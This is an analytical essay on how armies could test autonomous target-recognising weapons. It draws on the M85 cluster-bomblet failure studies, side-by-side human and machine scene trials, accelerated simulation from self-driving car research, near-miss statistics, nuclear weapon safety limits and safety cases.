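Engineers who have tested an ordinary missile at five and ten kilometres can use physics to predict what it will do at seven. Software that learned to recognise targets from examples may not be predictable in this way. The guidebook calls such software a black box, and one of the risks it lists is "unknown autonomous system performance in untested situations". Its example is a car that has learned to stop whenever it sees a certain shade of red, whether or not there is a stop sign. Tests would not reveal this if that colour always appeared with a sign.

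Testing every situation is impossible because, according to the guidebook, weather, ground, vegetation, bystanders, friendly forces and the enemy's actions can combine in billions or trillions of ways. Ordinary software can fail in untested situations too. Wood describes six F-22 fighters crossing the Pacific in February 2007 whose computers all crashed together at the international date line, disabling navigation and fuel systems and some communications. The aircraft got home and engineers soon fixed the fault, but no number of flights on one side of the line would have revealed it.

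Testers could predict more if they could see how a system reaches its decisions. Companies sometimes prevent this by keeping their software secret. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), another IDA study, reports that this has already happened with several military systems. Testers may also not know which systems need extra scrutiny. When a Pentagon office asked weapons programmes whether they involved AI, none replied, although the office had itself counted several hundred that did.

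The guidebook argues that no single method is enough, so testers should combine simulation, mathematical analysis, live trials and operational tests into one argument that the weapon is safe and effective. They should alternate between cheap methods that cover many cases and a few accurate trials that check the results. If the two disagree, the cheap method probably rests on a wrong assumption, which testers should correct before running it again.

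A small live trial is a weak check on a simulation, however. Suppose the simulation predicts an error rate of 0.1%, and 20 live shots produce no errors. A weapon with that error rate would pass this trial 98% of the time, but one with an error rate of 5%, fifty times higher, would still pass 36% of the time. The clean result is therefore less than three times as likely at the predicted rate as at the higher one.

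The guidebook recommends using the standards human operators already have to meet as the human benchmark. It warns that these standards may not exist for a given task or may not suit a machine, and says that tools for applying them are still in development. A training standard is also a weaker benchmark than the error rate of people doing the task, because it only sets the level a trainee has to reach.

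### A trial that missed most of the failures

Results from a large, careful trial can differ greatly from results in combat, as they did for the M85 bomblet. Israel developed the M85 for artillery shells, which typically carry 49 of the bomblets and scatter them over a target. Each one should explode on impact, and if it doesn't, a self-destruct device should set it off. A bomblet that still fails to explode remains on the ground as a dud, which can kill a civilian long after the war. Duds are not wrongful engagements, but they are easier to count because people can find them afterward.

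In 2007, some governments negotiating a treaty on cluster munitions wanted to exempt bomblets with self-destruct devices or failure rates below 1%. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) compared test results for the M85 bomblet with what clearance teams had found on the ground.

| Occasion | Failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| British planning assumption, Iraq, 2003 | 0.74% |
| Trial in Norway, 2005 | 2.3% |
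| Norwegian trials, 2006 (104 duds among 9,408 bomblets) | 1.11% |
| The same trials, strongest propellant charge | 1.47% |
| Iraq, 2003, from an expert's recollection of 2 to 4 duds per shell | 4% to 8% |
| Southern Lebanon, 2006, three sites | 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% |

The estimates from Lebanon are about ten times the Norwegian average, and chance cannot explain the gap. The 9,408 bomblets would have filled 192 shells. If bomblets from the same shell tended to fail together, with a correlation of 0.05, the sample would be equivalent to about 2,800 independent bomblets. Even then, the 95% interval for the test rate would run only from about 0.7% to 1.5%.

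A more serious objection to the sites, which King and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, is that they learned of strikes from clearance teams, who would not have reported a strike that left no duds. If each bomblet failed 1.11% of the time, independently of the others, 58% of shells would leave no duds, and the rest would have an average failure rate of about 2.6%. Selection could therefore more than double the apparent rate, but it could not raise it to 10%. The researchers also left out shells that had failed to open properly, which lowered their estimates. At one site this excluded 43 duds.

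Even Israel's use of the bomblet in Lebanon is disputed. Defence officials cited by Katz in *Safer Israeli cluster bombs not used* said the army had not bought it, but King and colleagues verified 19 strike sites through visits or interviews, backed by photographs. The maker claims a failure rate below 1%, according to Ynetnews, which also notes that Norwegian People's Aid, the study's publisher, campaigns for a ban on cluster munitions. However, one of the study's three researchers was chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment.

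Several conditions differed between the trials and the war:

- The test ground was hard, which helps the impact fuze to work.
- A stronger propellant charge makes the shell spin faster, which damages more bomblets. Israeli guns can fire a stronger charge than the Norwegian guns in the trials.
- The bomblets found in Lebanon dated from 1990 and were older than those in the trials.
- Many bomblets caught in Lebanese olive trees. Norway had planted spruce trees on its range for a trial in 1999, but none of the bomblets caught in them.

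None of these clearly explains a tenfold gap. The strongest charge in the Norwegian trials raised the failure rate only to 1.47%, and much of the ground in Lebanon was also hard. The weather was good, and the Israeli gun crews were not under fire. King and colleagues expect worse results on soft ground or with poorly trained crews.

The trials also provided very little evidence about the self-destruct device. Only 35 of the 9,408 bomblets needed it, because nearly all the others exploded on impact or never armed, and the device cannot set off an unarmed bomblet. It failed nine of those 35 times, a rate of 26%, with a 95% interval from about 12% to 43%. If mud or thick vegetation had stopped one armed bomblet in five from exploding on impact, about 6% of all bomblets would have become duds at the same self-destruct failure rate.

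A trial of target recognition can have the same weakness. If it shows the software 10,000 vehicles and only 35 of them are civilian lorries that resemble army lorries, it has tested the software 35 times on the distinction that matters for wrongful engagements.

Even a trial of 9,408 bomblets was too small to settle whether the failure rate was just below 1%. If the true rate had been 0.9%, a trial that size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of showing that it was below 1%. Sensor-fuzed weapons, which release a few bomblets that each search for a target, are closely related to the weapons at issue here. King and colleagues judged that live trials of them large enough for statistical significance would be prohibitively expensive.

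How testers combine trials also affects the result. Britain's defence ministry merged the 2.3% from the 2005 trial with the 0.74% from tests of newly made ammunition and reported 1.9%. Human Rights Watch (2006) gave a range of 1.3% to 2.3% based on tests, and the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2014) noted significant discrepancies among estimates for submunitions in general. Norwegian People's Aid reissued the study in 2025, after Lithuania had left the cluster munitions treaty. Its *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) argues that no newer cluster munition changes the study's main conclusions, but contains no new trial results.

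### People and machine judge the same scenes

In a side-by-side test, people and the machine watch the same recorded or staged scenes, and each decides whether to attack. This avoids much of the cost of live fire. It is also the strongest design available for comparing them, because neither side can get easier scenes by chance.

On each scene, both the people and the machine may be right, both may be wrong, only the people may be wrong, or only the machine may be wrong. Let *a* be the share of scenes on which only the people err and *b* the share on which only the machine errs. The errors they share cancel out, so the people's error rate minus the machine's is *a* − *b*. Scenes on which both are right or both are wrong therefore don't show which is better.

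To see how many scenes the comparison takes, score each scene +1 if only the people err, −1 if only the machine errs and 0 otherwise. The average score estimates *a* − *b*, and the variance of one score is *a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)². If people and machine were equally good, *a* − *b* would be zero and the variance would be *a* + *b*. With these two variances, the formula for a superiority test at 5% significance and 80% power becomes

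n = (1.645√(a + b) + 0.842√(a + b − (a − b)²))² / (a − b)²

If the people are wrong and the machine right on 2% of scenes, and the reverse is true on 1%, the test needs about 1,850 scenes. Only about 56 of them will help compare the two sides, 37 where the people are wrong and 19 where the machine is. The machine passes if it is the one in error on 21 or fewer of the 56. If the two sides were equally good, each would be as likely as the other to be wrong on any of these scenes, and the machine would pass by luck about 4% of the time.

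Having people and the machine judge the same scenes reduces the size of the trial most when both find the same scenes hard. The table keeps *a* at 2% and *b* at 1% and varies the share of scenes on which both err. The last column gives the number of scenes each side would need if people and machine judged different ones.

| Both err | People's error rate | Machine's error rate | Scenes, judged side by side | Scenes for each side, judged separately |
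| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 2% | 1% | 1,850 | 1,800 |
| 3% | 5% | 4% | 1,850 | 5,300 |
| 8% | 10% | 9% | 1,850 | 10,600 |

The test still needs many scenes when errors are rare. If *a* and *b* were ten times smaller, it would need about 18,500. Scenes with nothing a judge could mistake for a target increase the total without adding information.

Testers can also run each new software version on the whole library of recorded scenes, whereas a new version makes old combat engagements weaker evidence. The library loses its value if developers adjust the software until it does well on those scenes. The guidebook warns that such overfitting, in which software matches its examples too closely to cope with new ones, leads to overconfidence. Testers therefore need to keep some scenes hidden from the developers.

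The trial needs a range of human judges as well as enough scenes. If one analyst judges all 1,850 scenes, the result compares the machine only with that analyst. Soldiers differ in skill and training, so an army that wants to know how its crews perform has to test many of them. It should count one crew's judgements as a cluster, like engagements in the same operation.

### What recorded scenes leave out

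Whoever chooses the test scenes can decide the result. Suppose that on open roads people alone err on 2% of scenes and a machine alone on 0.5%, while in towns people err on 3% and the machine on 8%.

| Share of scenes in towns | Only people err | Only the machine errs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.1% | 1.25% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 4.25% |

If a tenth of the scenes are in towns, a test of about 2,900 scenes would probably show that the machine is better, but if half are in towns, the machine makes many more errors than people do. The two make errors at the same rate when towns make up about 23% of scenes. A single overall figure hides the effect of this mix. Reporting the results for each setting separately avoids the problem, provided each setting has enough scenes. A maker could get a good result without falsifying anything by supplying mostly footage from open roads.

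The test also needs a reliable record of what each scene contained. Testers know what they put in a staged scene, but when the scenes come from war, someone has to decide afterwards, often from the same video. The coalition mistook the Razzo family's homes in Mosul for a car-bomb factory, so a test using its footage and labels would have marked a machine wrong for recognising a house.

When people and machine disagree, a wrong record counts an error against whichever side was right. If the record were wrong at random in 10% of these cases, the apparent share of scenes on which only people err (*a*) would fall from 2% to 1.9%, and the share on which only the machine errs (*b*) would rise from 1% to 1.1%. The test would then need about 2,900 scenes instead of 1,850. If the record instead contained the same mistake people made in 40% of the scenes on which only they err, because analysts with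 the same training wrote it, the apparent values would be 1.2% and 1.8%, and the machine would look worse than people although it makes fewer errors.

People who judge recordings in a quiet room are also not in danger, and they may be rested and careful. Heller expects machines to have an advantage because soldiers suffer from fear, anger and fatigue, so a test without these may underestimate that advantage. People may also take less care when no one will die, which would exaggerate it. A recording also takes away options that a soldier would have in the field, such as moving closer, waiting, or asking someone on the ground. The machine's advantage in the test could therefore be larger or smaller than in combat.

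Footage from before a weapon entered service also can't show how the enemy will adapt to it. Porter and colleagues recommend that testers measure how quickly an adversary finds a new weakness and how quickly the developers can repair it. Those measurements would give an army information about the next war that it can't get from scores on a fixed set of scenes.

Porter and colleagues also propose a way to bring the test closer to combat. Some systems are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly, so they suggest treating them like junior doctors. The army would train the machine in every skill but let it use only the least risky ones, under supervision. During exercises and operations, the machine would record what it would have done with the riskier skills, and it would gain more freedom as it showed that it was safe. A targeting system could log its own choices while soldiers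 made the decisions, under real danger and in scenes that testers had not chosen.

If such a system had run alongside 1% of Ukraine's drone strikes in 2025, it would have logged about 8,200 decisions, more than four times the 1,850 in the example. But a person chose to attack in all of those cases, so the log would miss the errors that only the machine would make, when it would have fired and the soldiers held back. In those cases the vehicle drives on, and nobody learns whether it was an army lorry or a farmer's unless somebody follows it or stops it.

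## Simulation, accelerated testing and near misses

Combat records and live trials contain few wrongful engagements. Road researchers have the same problem with crashes and deal with it in three ways. They stage dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road and then correct the results for the difference, they replay past fatal crashes with software in the driver's place, and they count near misses. An army could try all three with autonomous weapons.

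### Accelerated testing

A simulated car can cover millions of miles, but in ordinary traffic it will hardly ever crash. In accelerated testing, the cars around it do dangerous things, such as cutting in, far more often than real drivers would. Testers then give each crash a weight that cancels out the exaggeration. Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in Nature in 2023, start from a standard formula for this. Let *x* be one test episode, such as 400 metres of motorway driving with everything the surrounding cars do. *P*(*x*) is the probability of that episode in ordinary traffic, and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the altered traffic. After *n* episodes,

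crash rate ≈ (1/*n*) × the sum of *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over all episodes that end in a crash

If a certain cut-in happens in one of every 10,000 episodes on real roads and one of every ten in the test, each crash it causes in the test counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimate is right on average only if *q*(*x*) is above zero for every episode that could end in a crash, so testers can make such a situation rarer than it is on real roads but cannot leave it out.

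Testers need about 30 crashes to estimate a crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence. The simulated car had 1.58 crashes per 10 million episodes in ordinary traffic, so they would have needed about 190 million episodes. Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to choose when a nearby car should do something dangerous. They trained it only on moments when a crash was possible, which meant discarding more than 99% of the simulated driving. In the resulting traffic the car crashed about 20,000 times as often, and the same precision took about 91,000 episodes, roughly 2,100 times fewer. The saving was smaller than the increase in crashes because each crash had to be weighted to correct for the altered traffic, and crashes with very different weights give a less precise estimate than the same number of equally weighted ones. The researchers also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on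 two test tracks, where they needed 156 and 117 tests instead of more than 20 million on each track.

An estimate to within 30% can show that a car is several times worse than human drivers, but not that it is 20% better.

Some of the same researchers have since turned the method into a test that outside bodies could run on any car. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applied it to Autoware, a free driving system. Over about 3,500 simulated laps of a town circuit, they estimated three crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. They also found a fault they had not been looking for. When another car edged into a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes planned a new path and then froze. Its developers corrected this. Accelerated testing was hardly necessary for software with such a high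 crash rate, since 10,000 miles of ordinary simulated driving would have contained about 30 crashes.

The method can miss errors that a weapon makes in situations people handle well. *Part I* of the same study (2026) uses a model of a human driver as a stand-in for the car under test to decide which moments are dangerous, so testers have no reason to stage a situation more often if only the machine fails in it. Suppose a weapon test spends half of its 1,000 trials on a rare situation that people find hard and draws the other half from ordinary conditions. The weapon errs only in a different situation, which makes up one engagement in 1,000, and there it errs half the time. Its true error rate is therefore 0.05%. The test has a 78% chance of finding no error. If it does find one, that error counts double, because ordinary conditions got only half the trials, and the estimate comes out at 0.2%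 or more. The average over many such tests would be correct, but an army would probably run only one.

### When the assumed frequencies are wrong

The weights depend on *P*(*x*), the testers' model of how often each situation arises. Suppose a weapon errs in half of its engagements involving snow-covered tractors and in no others. The testers believe such tractors appear in one engagement in 1,000, and they include them in 1,000 of 2,000 simulated engagements. About 500 of the simulated engagements end in an error. Each error has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimated error rate is 500 × 0.002 / 2,000, or 0.05%. If the tractors really appear in one engagement in 100, the true error rate is 0.5%.

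More trials would not correct the estimate. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.046% to 0.054%, and a hundred times as many trials would narrow that to between 0.0496% and 0.0504%, but the true rate is 0.5%. If soldiers err in 0.1% of engagements, the testers would report that the weapon makes half as many errors as people when it makes five times as many.

Traffic simulators have contained mistakes far larger than this. Many assume that drivers' departures from their expected acceleration follow a bell curve. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared this curve with recorded driving from the United States, Europe and China and found that it understated extreme departures more than 10,000-fold. A simulation of human drivers based on the bell curve produced no crashes in 35.3 million miles, a distance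 over which real drivers would have had about 70. A curve that allows for more extreme behaviour gave 3.1 crashes per million miles, against about two in reality. Chance could explain that difference, but the reported test score implies that the 3.1 rests on only four or five simulated crashes, so the model's true rate could be anywhere from about one to eight per million miles.

On roads, researchers can at least measure the frequencies and correct for changes in them. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that detects changes in test conditions between periods, such as more U-turns or more large vehicles cutting in. Reweighting the results of one period to match two later ones left errors of 0.96% and 0.50%.

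An army could also count how often its weapon meets snow-covered tractors. If they figure in one engagement in 100, it would need about 9,600 engagements to measure that frequency to within 20%. But the enemy helps to set the frequencies in war, and once it learns of the weakness it has every reason to exploit it. The same 2,000 trials are compatible with very different error rates:

| Share of engagements with snow-covered tractors | Weapon's error rate |
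| --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 5% |
| All | 50% |

The trials do establish the 50%, which doesn't depend on any assumed frequency. As in a side-by-side test, it would be better for testers to report results for each situation separately, so that commanders could apply their own forecast of how often each will arise.

### Scenario-based testing and its critics

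Much road testing doesn't use the weights. In scenario-based testing, developers choose dangerous situations, run the car through them and fix what goes wrong. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that this gives no rule for when to stop and no estimate of the risk that remains. A long list of corrected faults doesn't show how much risk remains either. The paper cites a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation, so correcting them does little for safety.

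*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) similarly criticizes the Carla Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving software. The ranking adds up failures in easy and critical test cases without relating the mix of cases to real traffic, and it includes failures that were not the tested car's fault.

Zhao and colleagues show that neither random driving nor chosen scenarios is always better at finding faults, and the same holds for weapons. Suppose an army can run 200 trials of a weapon that it will use in 20 kinds of setting. It can either pick engagements at random, in proportion to how often each setting occurs in real use, or run ten trials in each setting.

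| Fault | Chance that random trials miss it | Chance that ten trials per setting miss it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errs half the time in a setting that makes up 1 engagement in 1,000 | 90% | 0.1% |
| Errs 1% of the time in a setting that makes up half of all engagements | 37% | 90% |

The second fault causes ten times as many wrongful engagements as the first, and the chosen scenarios would probably miss it.

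One reply is that scenario tests are meant to check basic skills, not to measure a rate. Liu and colleagues compare theirs to a driving licence test, in which Autoware showed six of 14 skills, and they estimate the crash rate separately with weighted simulation. Their confidence level for each skill assumes that a car which passes one case will probably pass similar ones. Software that has learned from examples may not behave that way, as with the car in the Pentagon guidebook that stops for a particular shade of red.

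Zhao and colleagues accept that testers can get an error rate from chosen scenarios by multiplying the failure rate in each scenario by its frequency in real use and adding up the results. That answers the objection in principle, but the estimate again depends on assumed frequencies. Zhao and colleagues also propose a check on the simulator. In their example, the car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on real roads (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other. The simulator fails at first, with only 83% confidence, but passes after its makers improve it and the simulated rate rises to 2.9%.

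They acknowledge that the check is much weaker for rare events, because a small real-world sample will usually contain no failures. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the proposed ways of reducing road testing and concluded that all had substantial shortcomings and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

### What a battlefield simulator would need

Besides the frequencies, a battlefield simulator would have to reproduce what the weapon's sensors pick up. Road simulators often leave this out. When Liu and colleagues tested a real car running Autoware, they gave its software the true positions of the surrounding vehicles instead of making it find them with its cameras. This is a reasonable shortcut for studying how a car reacts to other traffic, but a weapon's test has to measure errors such as mistaking a bus for an army truck. Those errors cannot occur if the simulator supplies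 the identity of each object.

Feng and colleagues modelled the road layout and the other vehicles but not the weather, which they say would require large amounts of additional data. A simulator for a weapon would also need to model the weather, smoke, damaged vehicles, decoys and the behaviour of civilians under fire.

A combat simulator would also need a reliable human record to match. Liu and colleagues simulated human drivers who crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash data. They made each driver occasionally overlook a nearby vehicle, and adjusted the probabilities of such mistakes until the mix of crash types matched the statistics. The close agreement is partly a result of this tuning, so it is better evidence that the tuning worked than that the simulator would predict crashes in a new city. An army that tuned its simulator the same way would first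 have to choose a human error rate. For the air war in Iraq, it could choose the official figure of 0.64% of strikes killing civilians or the ground survey's figure of 20%.

### Replaying past errors

Crash replay uses real events, so investigators don't have to invent dangerous situations. They reconstruct a fatal crash from police records, then run it in simulation with the software driving one of the vehicles. If the software avoids 90 of 100 such crashes, it appears to be 90% safer than people.

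That conclusion doesn't follow, because the sample contains only crashes that people failed to avoid. The software can only match them or do better. Replay doesn't show how often the software would crash where human drivers did not. New scenarios built from crash data have the same limit. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes a simulator called CrashSim, whose crashes closely match the mix of types in real ones. Such scenarios are a good test of whether a machine avoids the crashes that people have, but its own crashes may be of a different kind.

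The gap could be wider for weapons. Suppose soldiers wrongly attacked 100 targets in a campaign, and a machine replaying those cases would have attacked only ten of them. The soldiers also looked at 10,000 civilian vehicles and held their fire. If the machine would have attacked 1% of these, it would have made 110 wrongful attacks to the soldiers' 100, despite avoiding 90 of their errors.

A fair replay would therefore have to include occasions when soldiers decided not to fire, and an army would need the sensor data from all of them. The army could also replay only the errors it knew about. In the Iraqi towns Khan and Gopal surveyed, the coalition had probably detected fewer than one in five of its deadly strikes. The errors missing from the replay would mostly be those nobody noticed from the air, and a machine working from the same video might well repeat them.

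### Near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes. A usual measure is the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another arriving there, with zero meaning a collision. Researchers use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that also estimates floods higher than any on record, to extrapolate from close calls to crashes. They choose a threshold, say 1.5 seconds, and study how quickly the cases thin out below it. In theory, if the threshold is strict enough, the share of near misses that go all the way to a collision is approximately

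(1 + ξ*z*)^(−1/ξ)

Here *z* is the distance from the threshold to a collision, divided by a scale that describes how spread out the near misses are. The shape ξ describes how fast extreme cases die away, and when it is zero the formula becomes e^(−*z*). If the scale is 0.25 seconds, *z* is 1.5/0.25, or 6. For 1,000 near misses, the forecast then depends heavily on the shape:

| Shape ξ | Crashes expected per 1,000 near misses |
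| --- | --- |
| −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 9.1 |

Researchers have to estimate both the shape and the scale from the near misses. If the true shape is zero, 1,000 near misses would give a forecast with a 95% interval of roughly one to six crashes. This is somewhat better than counting the two or three crashes that would probably have happened in the meantime. With 100 near misses, the forecast would be 0.25 crashes, with an interval from about 0.02 to 3.5.

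The curve that Chen and colleagues fitted to drivers' behaviour has the same mathematical form, with a positive shape parameter. Their simulation produced a crash rate close to the real one, which is modest evidence that this kind of extrapolation can get the order of magnitude right, but it can also fail completely. Liu and colleagues sorted Autoware's behaviour in each test case by how much safety margin it kept, and recorded collisions separately. The table gives the share of cases that ended in a collision and the share in which Autoware avoided one but kept only the smallest class of margin as the other vehicle approached.

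| Situation | Collisions | Smallest margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car in the next lane drifts over | 0% | 51% |
| Car merges into a roundabout | 46% | 53% |
| Car turns left across Autoware's path | 56% | 0% |

The testers chose hard cases, so these results don't show how often such events happen on real roads. Still, anyone who judged Autoware by its near misses would have worried about the drifting car and overlooked the left turn. In the left-turn cases, Autoware mostly either collided or kept far away, so there were no near misses to extrapolate from.

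A weapon that recognises targets could behave in the same way. Its software typically gives each object a score and fires only if the score exceeds a threshold, such as 0.90, so a civilian lorry that scores 0.88 would be a near miss. Near misses like this could show early on that the software may confuse certain lorries with targets, but they would not reveal objects that it misidentifies with high confidence, because those score above the threshold. Image-recognition software made this kind of error with the static-like patterns in the study that Scharre describes.

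Someone would also have to find out what the object was. If the lorry that scored 0.88 belonged to the army, the weapon missed a legitimate target, and the event should be counted separately.

Another candidate is an attack that an operator or the weapon breaks off at the last moment. A rise in such cases might mean the software is choosing worse targets or crews have become more careful, so the count is hard to interpret unless each record includes the reason.

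A weapon that returns to base could easily store the scores, since its software calculates them anyway. A drone that destroys itself would have to transmit them first. Armies may keep such logs for their own use, but the published combat records contain nothing similar. Ukraine's totals count confirmed hits, and the coalition's assessments in Iraq began with completed strikes.

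## Design arguments, safety cases and prior knowledge

Airliners, nuclear reactors and nuclear bombs must meet failure limits so strict that no trial before they enter service could show they meet them. Their engineers instead use the design to argue that the limits are met, and an army could try to do the same for an autonomous weapon.

### Limits beyond the reach of testing

The best-known limit applies to civil airliners, which should have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write that a critical system that barely met this limit would still have about a one-in-ten chance of failing somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an airliner has many critical systems.

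In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails about once in 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years.

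Finding and fixing bugs doesn't shorten the required testing enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug was removed and on 0.08% after its sixth. Extending that trend, they estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the airliner standard, and that finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years.

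Engineers deal with broken parts by fitting several copies, since separate parts rarely break at the same moment. Copies of a program all contain the same bugs, so some developers have separate teams write three versions and let them vote. If each version errs once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will err together about three times in a trillion runs. But testing cannot establish that the versions fail independently. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they instead fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint errors than independent failures would produce.

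Aviation regulators responded by excluding software faults from the one-in-a-billion limit. The guidance for airliner software that Littlewood and Strigini quote set no numerical limit, because no available method could show that software met one. It called for good practice and documentation. British nuclear inspectors instead capped the reliability that could be claimed for safety software, at one failure in 10,000 demands in their draft guide of 1991. A plant that needed higher reliability had to have separate protection. In a later paper, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood still called the levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

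A weapon may need only modest reliability to make fewer errors than soldiers. If soldiers err in one engagement in 100, a few thousand engagements could show whether a machine does better. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about surgery, where people fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk.

The same problem arises for a weapon that watches a busy road. If 100,000 civilian vehicles pass and it may attack no more than one, its error rate can be no higher than one in 100,000. Testers can show the software recorded vehicles much faster than real ones drive past. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that makes one decision a month, tested at ten decisions a second, would need only 16 days to reach the airliner standard. But someone also has to know the right answer for every test case.

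### How nuclear weapons meet one in a million

The United States has had numerical limits on the risk of accidental nuclear detonation since 1968, when Carl Walske, the defence secretary's assistant for atomic energy, set them. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, an engineer's account from Sandia National Laboratories, gives the text. In normal storage and operation, the chance that a malfunction sets off a nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion per weapon over its lifetime. In abnormal conditions, such as a crash or a fire, it must not exceed one in a million per accident. Both limits apply before the weapon receives the signal that prepares it for arming. If the conventional explosive detonates at a single point, the chance of a nuclear detonation must be less than one in a million. Before 1968, agencies quoted probabilities without making clear whether they applied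 to one weapon or all of them, or to a year or a lifetime.

Accident records could never show that weapons meet these limits. If 100 weapons had been through crashes and fires without a nuclear detonation, the upper confidence bound would be about 3% per accident, 30,000 times the limit. Such a record would also count near misses as successes. In 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the accident damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms in one of its bombs. A single low-voltage switch kept the firing signal from the explosives.

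Sandia's engineers began burning and crushing components to see how they failed. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead touched. The engineers then designed weapons to become safe however an accident unfolded. They put the critical parts behind barriers that keep out stray energy (isolation). A switch lets energy through the barrier only when it receives a complex signal that no accident is likely to produce (incompatibility). A critical part also fails early, for example by melting before the barrier does, so that the weapon can no longer detonate (inoperability).

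To get from there to one in a million, engineers multiply the failure rates of separate safety subsystems. If two subsystems each fail in one accident in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both would fail together in one accident in a million. The engineers then need about 3,000 clean tests of each subsystem instead of three million of the whole weapon. Weaver warns that the multiplication is valid only if the failures are truly independent, which becomes harder to achieve as a design grows more complex. If some kind of fire defeated both subsystems in one accident in 100,000, the true figure would be about 11 times the limit of one in a million.

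### Errors of judgement

Walske's limits concern detonations caused by a malfunction in the weapon. An autonomous weapon can carry out a wrongful engagement even when every part works and an operator has activated it properly. Nuclear safety engineering is therefore a good model for preventing accidental firing in storage, but a much poorer one for preventing wrongful engagements such as an attack on a bus.

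Incompatibility shows the difficulty best. Sandia's engineers could invent a signal for nuclear weapons that nothing in a crash resembles. A target-recognising weapon responds to the appearance of an army lorry, which civilian lorries share and an enemy can alter. A Harpy comes closer to the nuclear design because it attacks the source of a radar signal.

Independence is also hard to achieve. Suppose a weapon fires only if two recognisers agree, one using a camera and the other an infrared sensor, and each mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for targets. If their errors were independent, both would misidentify one vehicle in 10,000. But if all the errors come from the 2% of vehicles that look most like military ones, and each recogniser independently misidentifies half of those, both will misidentify one vehicle in 200. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same effect in software, where separately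 written versions still fail together because some inputs are harder than others.

In *Design Strategy for a Formally Verified Reliable Computing Platform*, Butler, Caldwell and Di Vito (1991) advised designers to prefer techniques that mathematics can describe completely over more powerful ones that only simulation and testing can assess. A recogniser trained on examples is one of the latter. A proof of correctness also needs a formal description of what the software should do, and nobody can write a formal description that distinguishes an army lorry from a farmer's lorry of the same model.

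Simple parts around the recogniser can still meet the older standard. Engineers can verify by conventional means that a weapon will not fire outside a set area, after a set time or once it has lost its position. In their 2020 paper on road testing, Zhao and colleagues place similar hopes in a car's safety monitors, which can stop the car without using any learned software. But a car's monitor only has to detect that something is in the way, whatever it is, while a weapon's monitor would have to determine whether the vehicle ahead is civilian, which is what the recogniser gets wrong. These parts can therefore limit where and when a weapon errs, but they do little to reduce how often it errs within those limits.

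### Safety cases

A safety case is the usual way to present such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), using a 2007 British Ministry of Defence definition, describes it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operating context. The developer writes it and has to state the objectives, the arguments, the evidence for them and the scope within which they hold. Reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them.

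For a weapon, the main claim might be that fewer than one engagement in 1,000 will be wrongful when it attacks armoured vehicles in open desert. That would rest on at least five narrower claims:

- The weapon fires only inside the area its operator has set.
- In trials on desert scenes, its recogniser stayed below the limit.
- The vehicles in the area are the mix that the trials assumed.
- The software in the field is the version that the testers tried.
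- The enemy has not found a way to deceive it.

If reviewers are 95% sure of each of the five claims, and their doubts are independent, they can be only 77% sure of all five. Suppose the error rate is 0.1% if all five hold and 2% if any fails. Reviewers should then expect a rate of about 0.5%, five times the limit. Writing out the argument makes this calculation possible, which is an advantage over a test report. The probabilities are still largely opinion, and Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert judgement to remain part of such cases. Critics also say that safety cases give false assurance, because an adequate one is very difficult to write and review.

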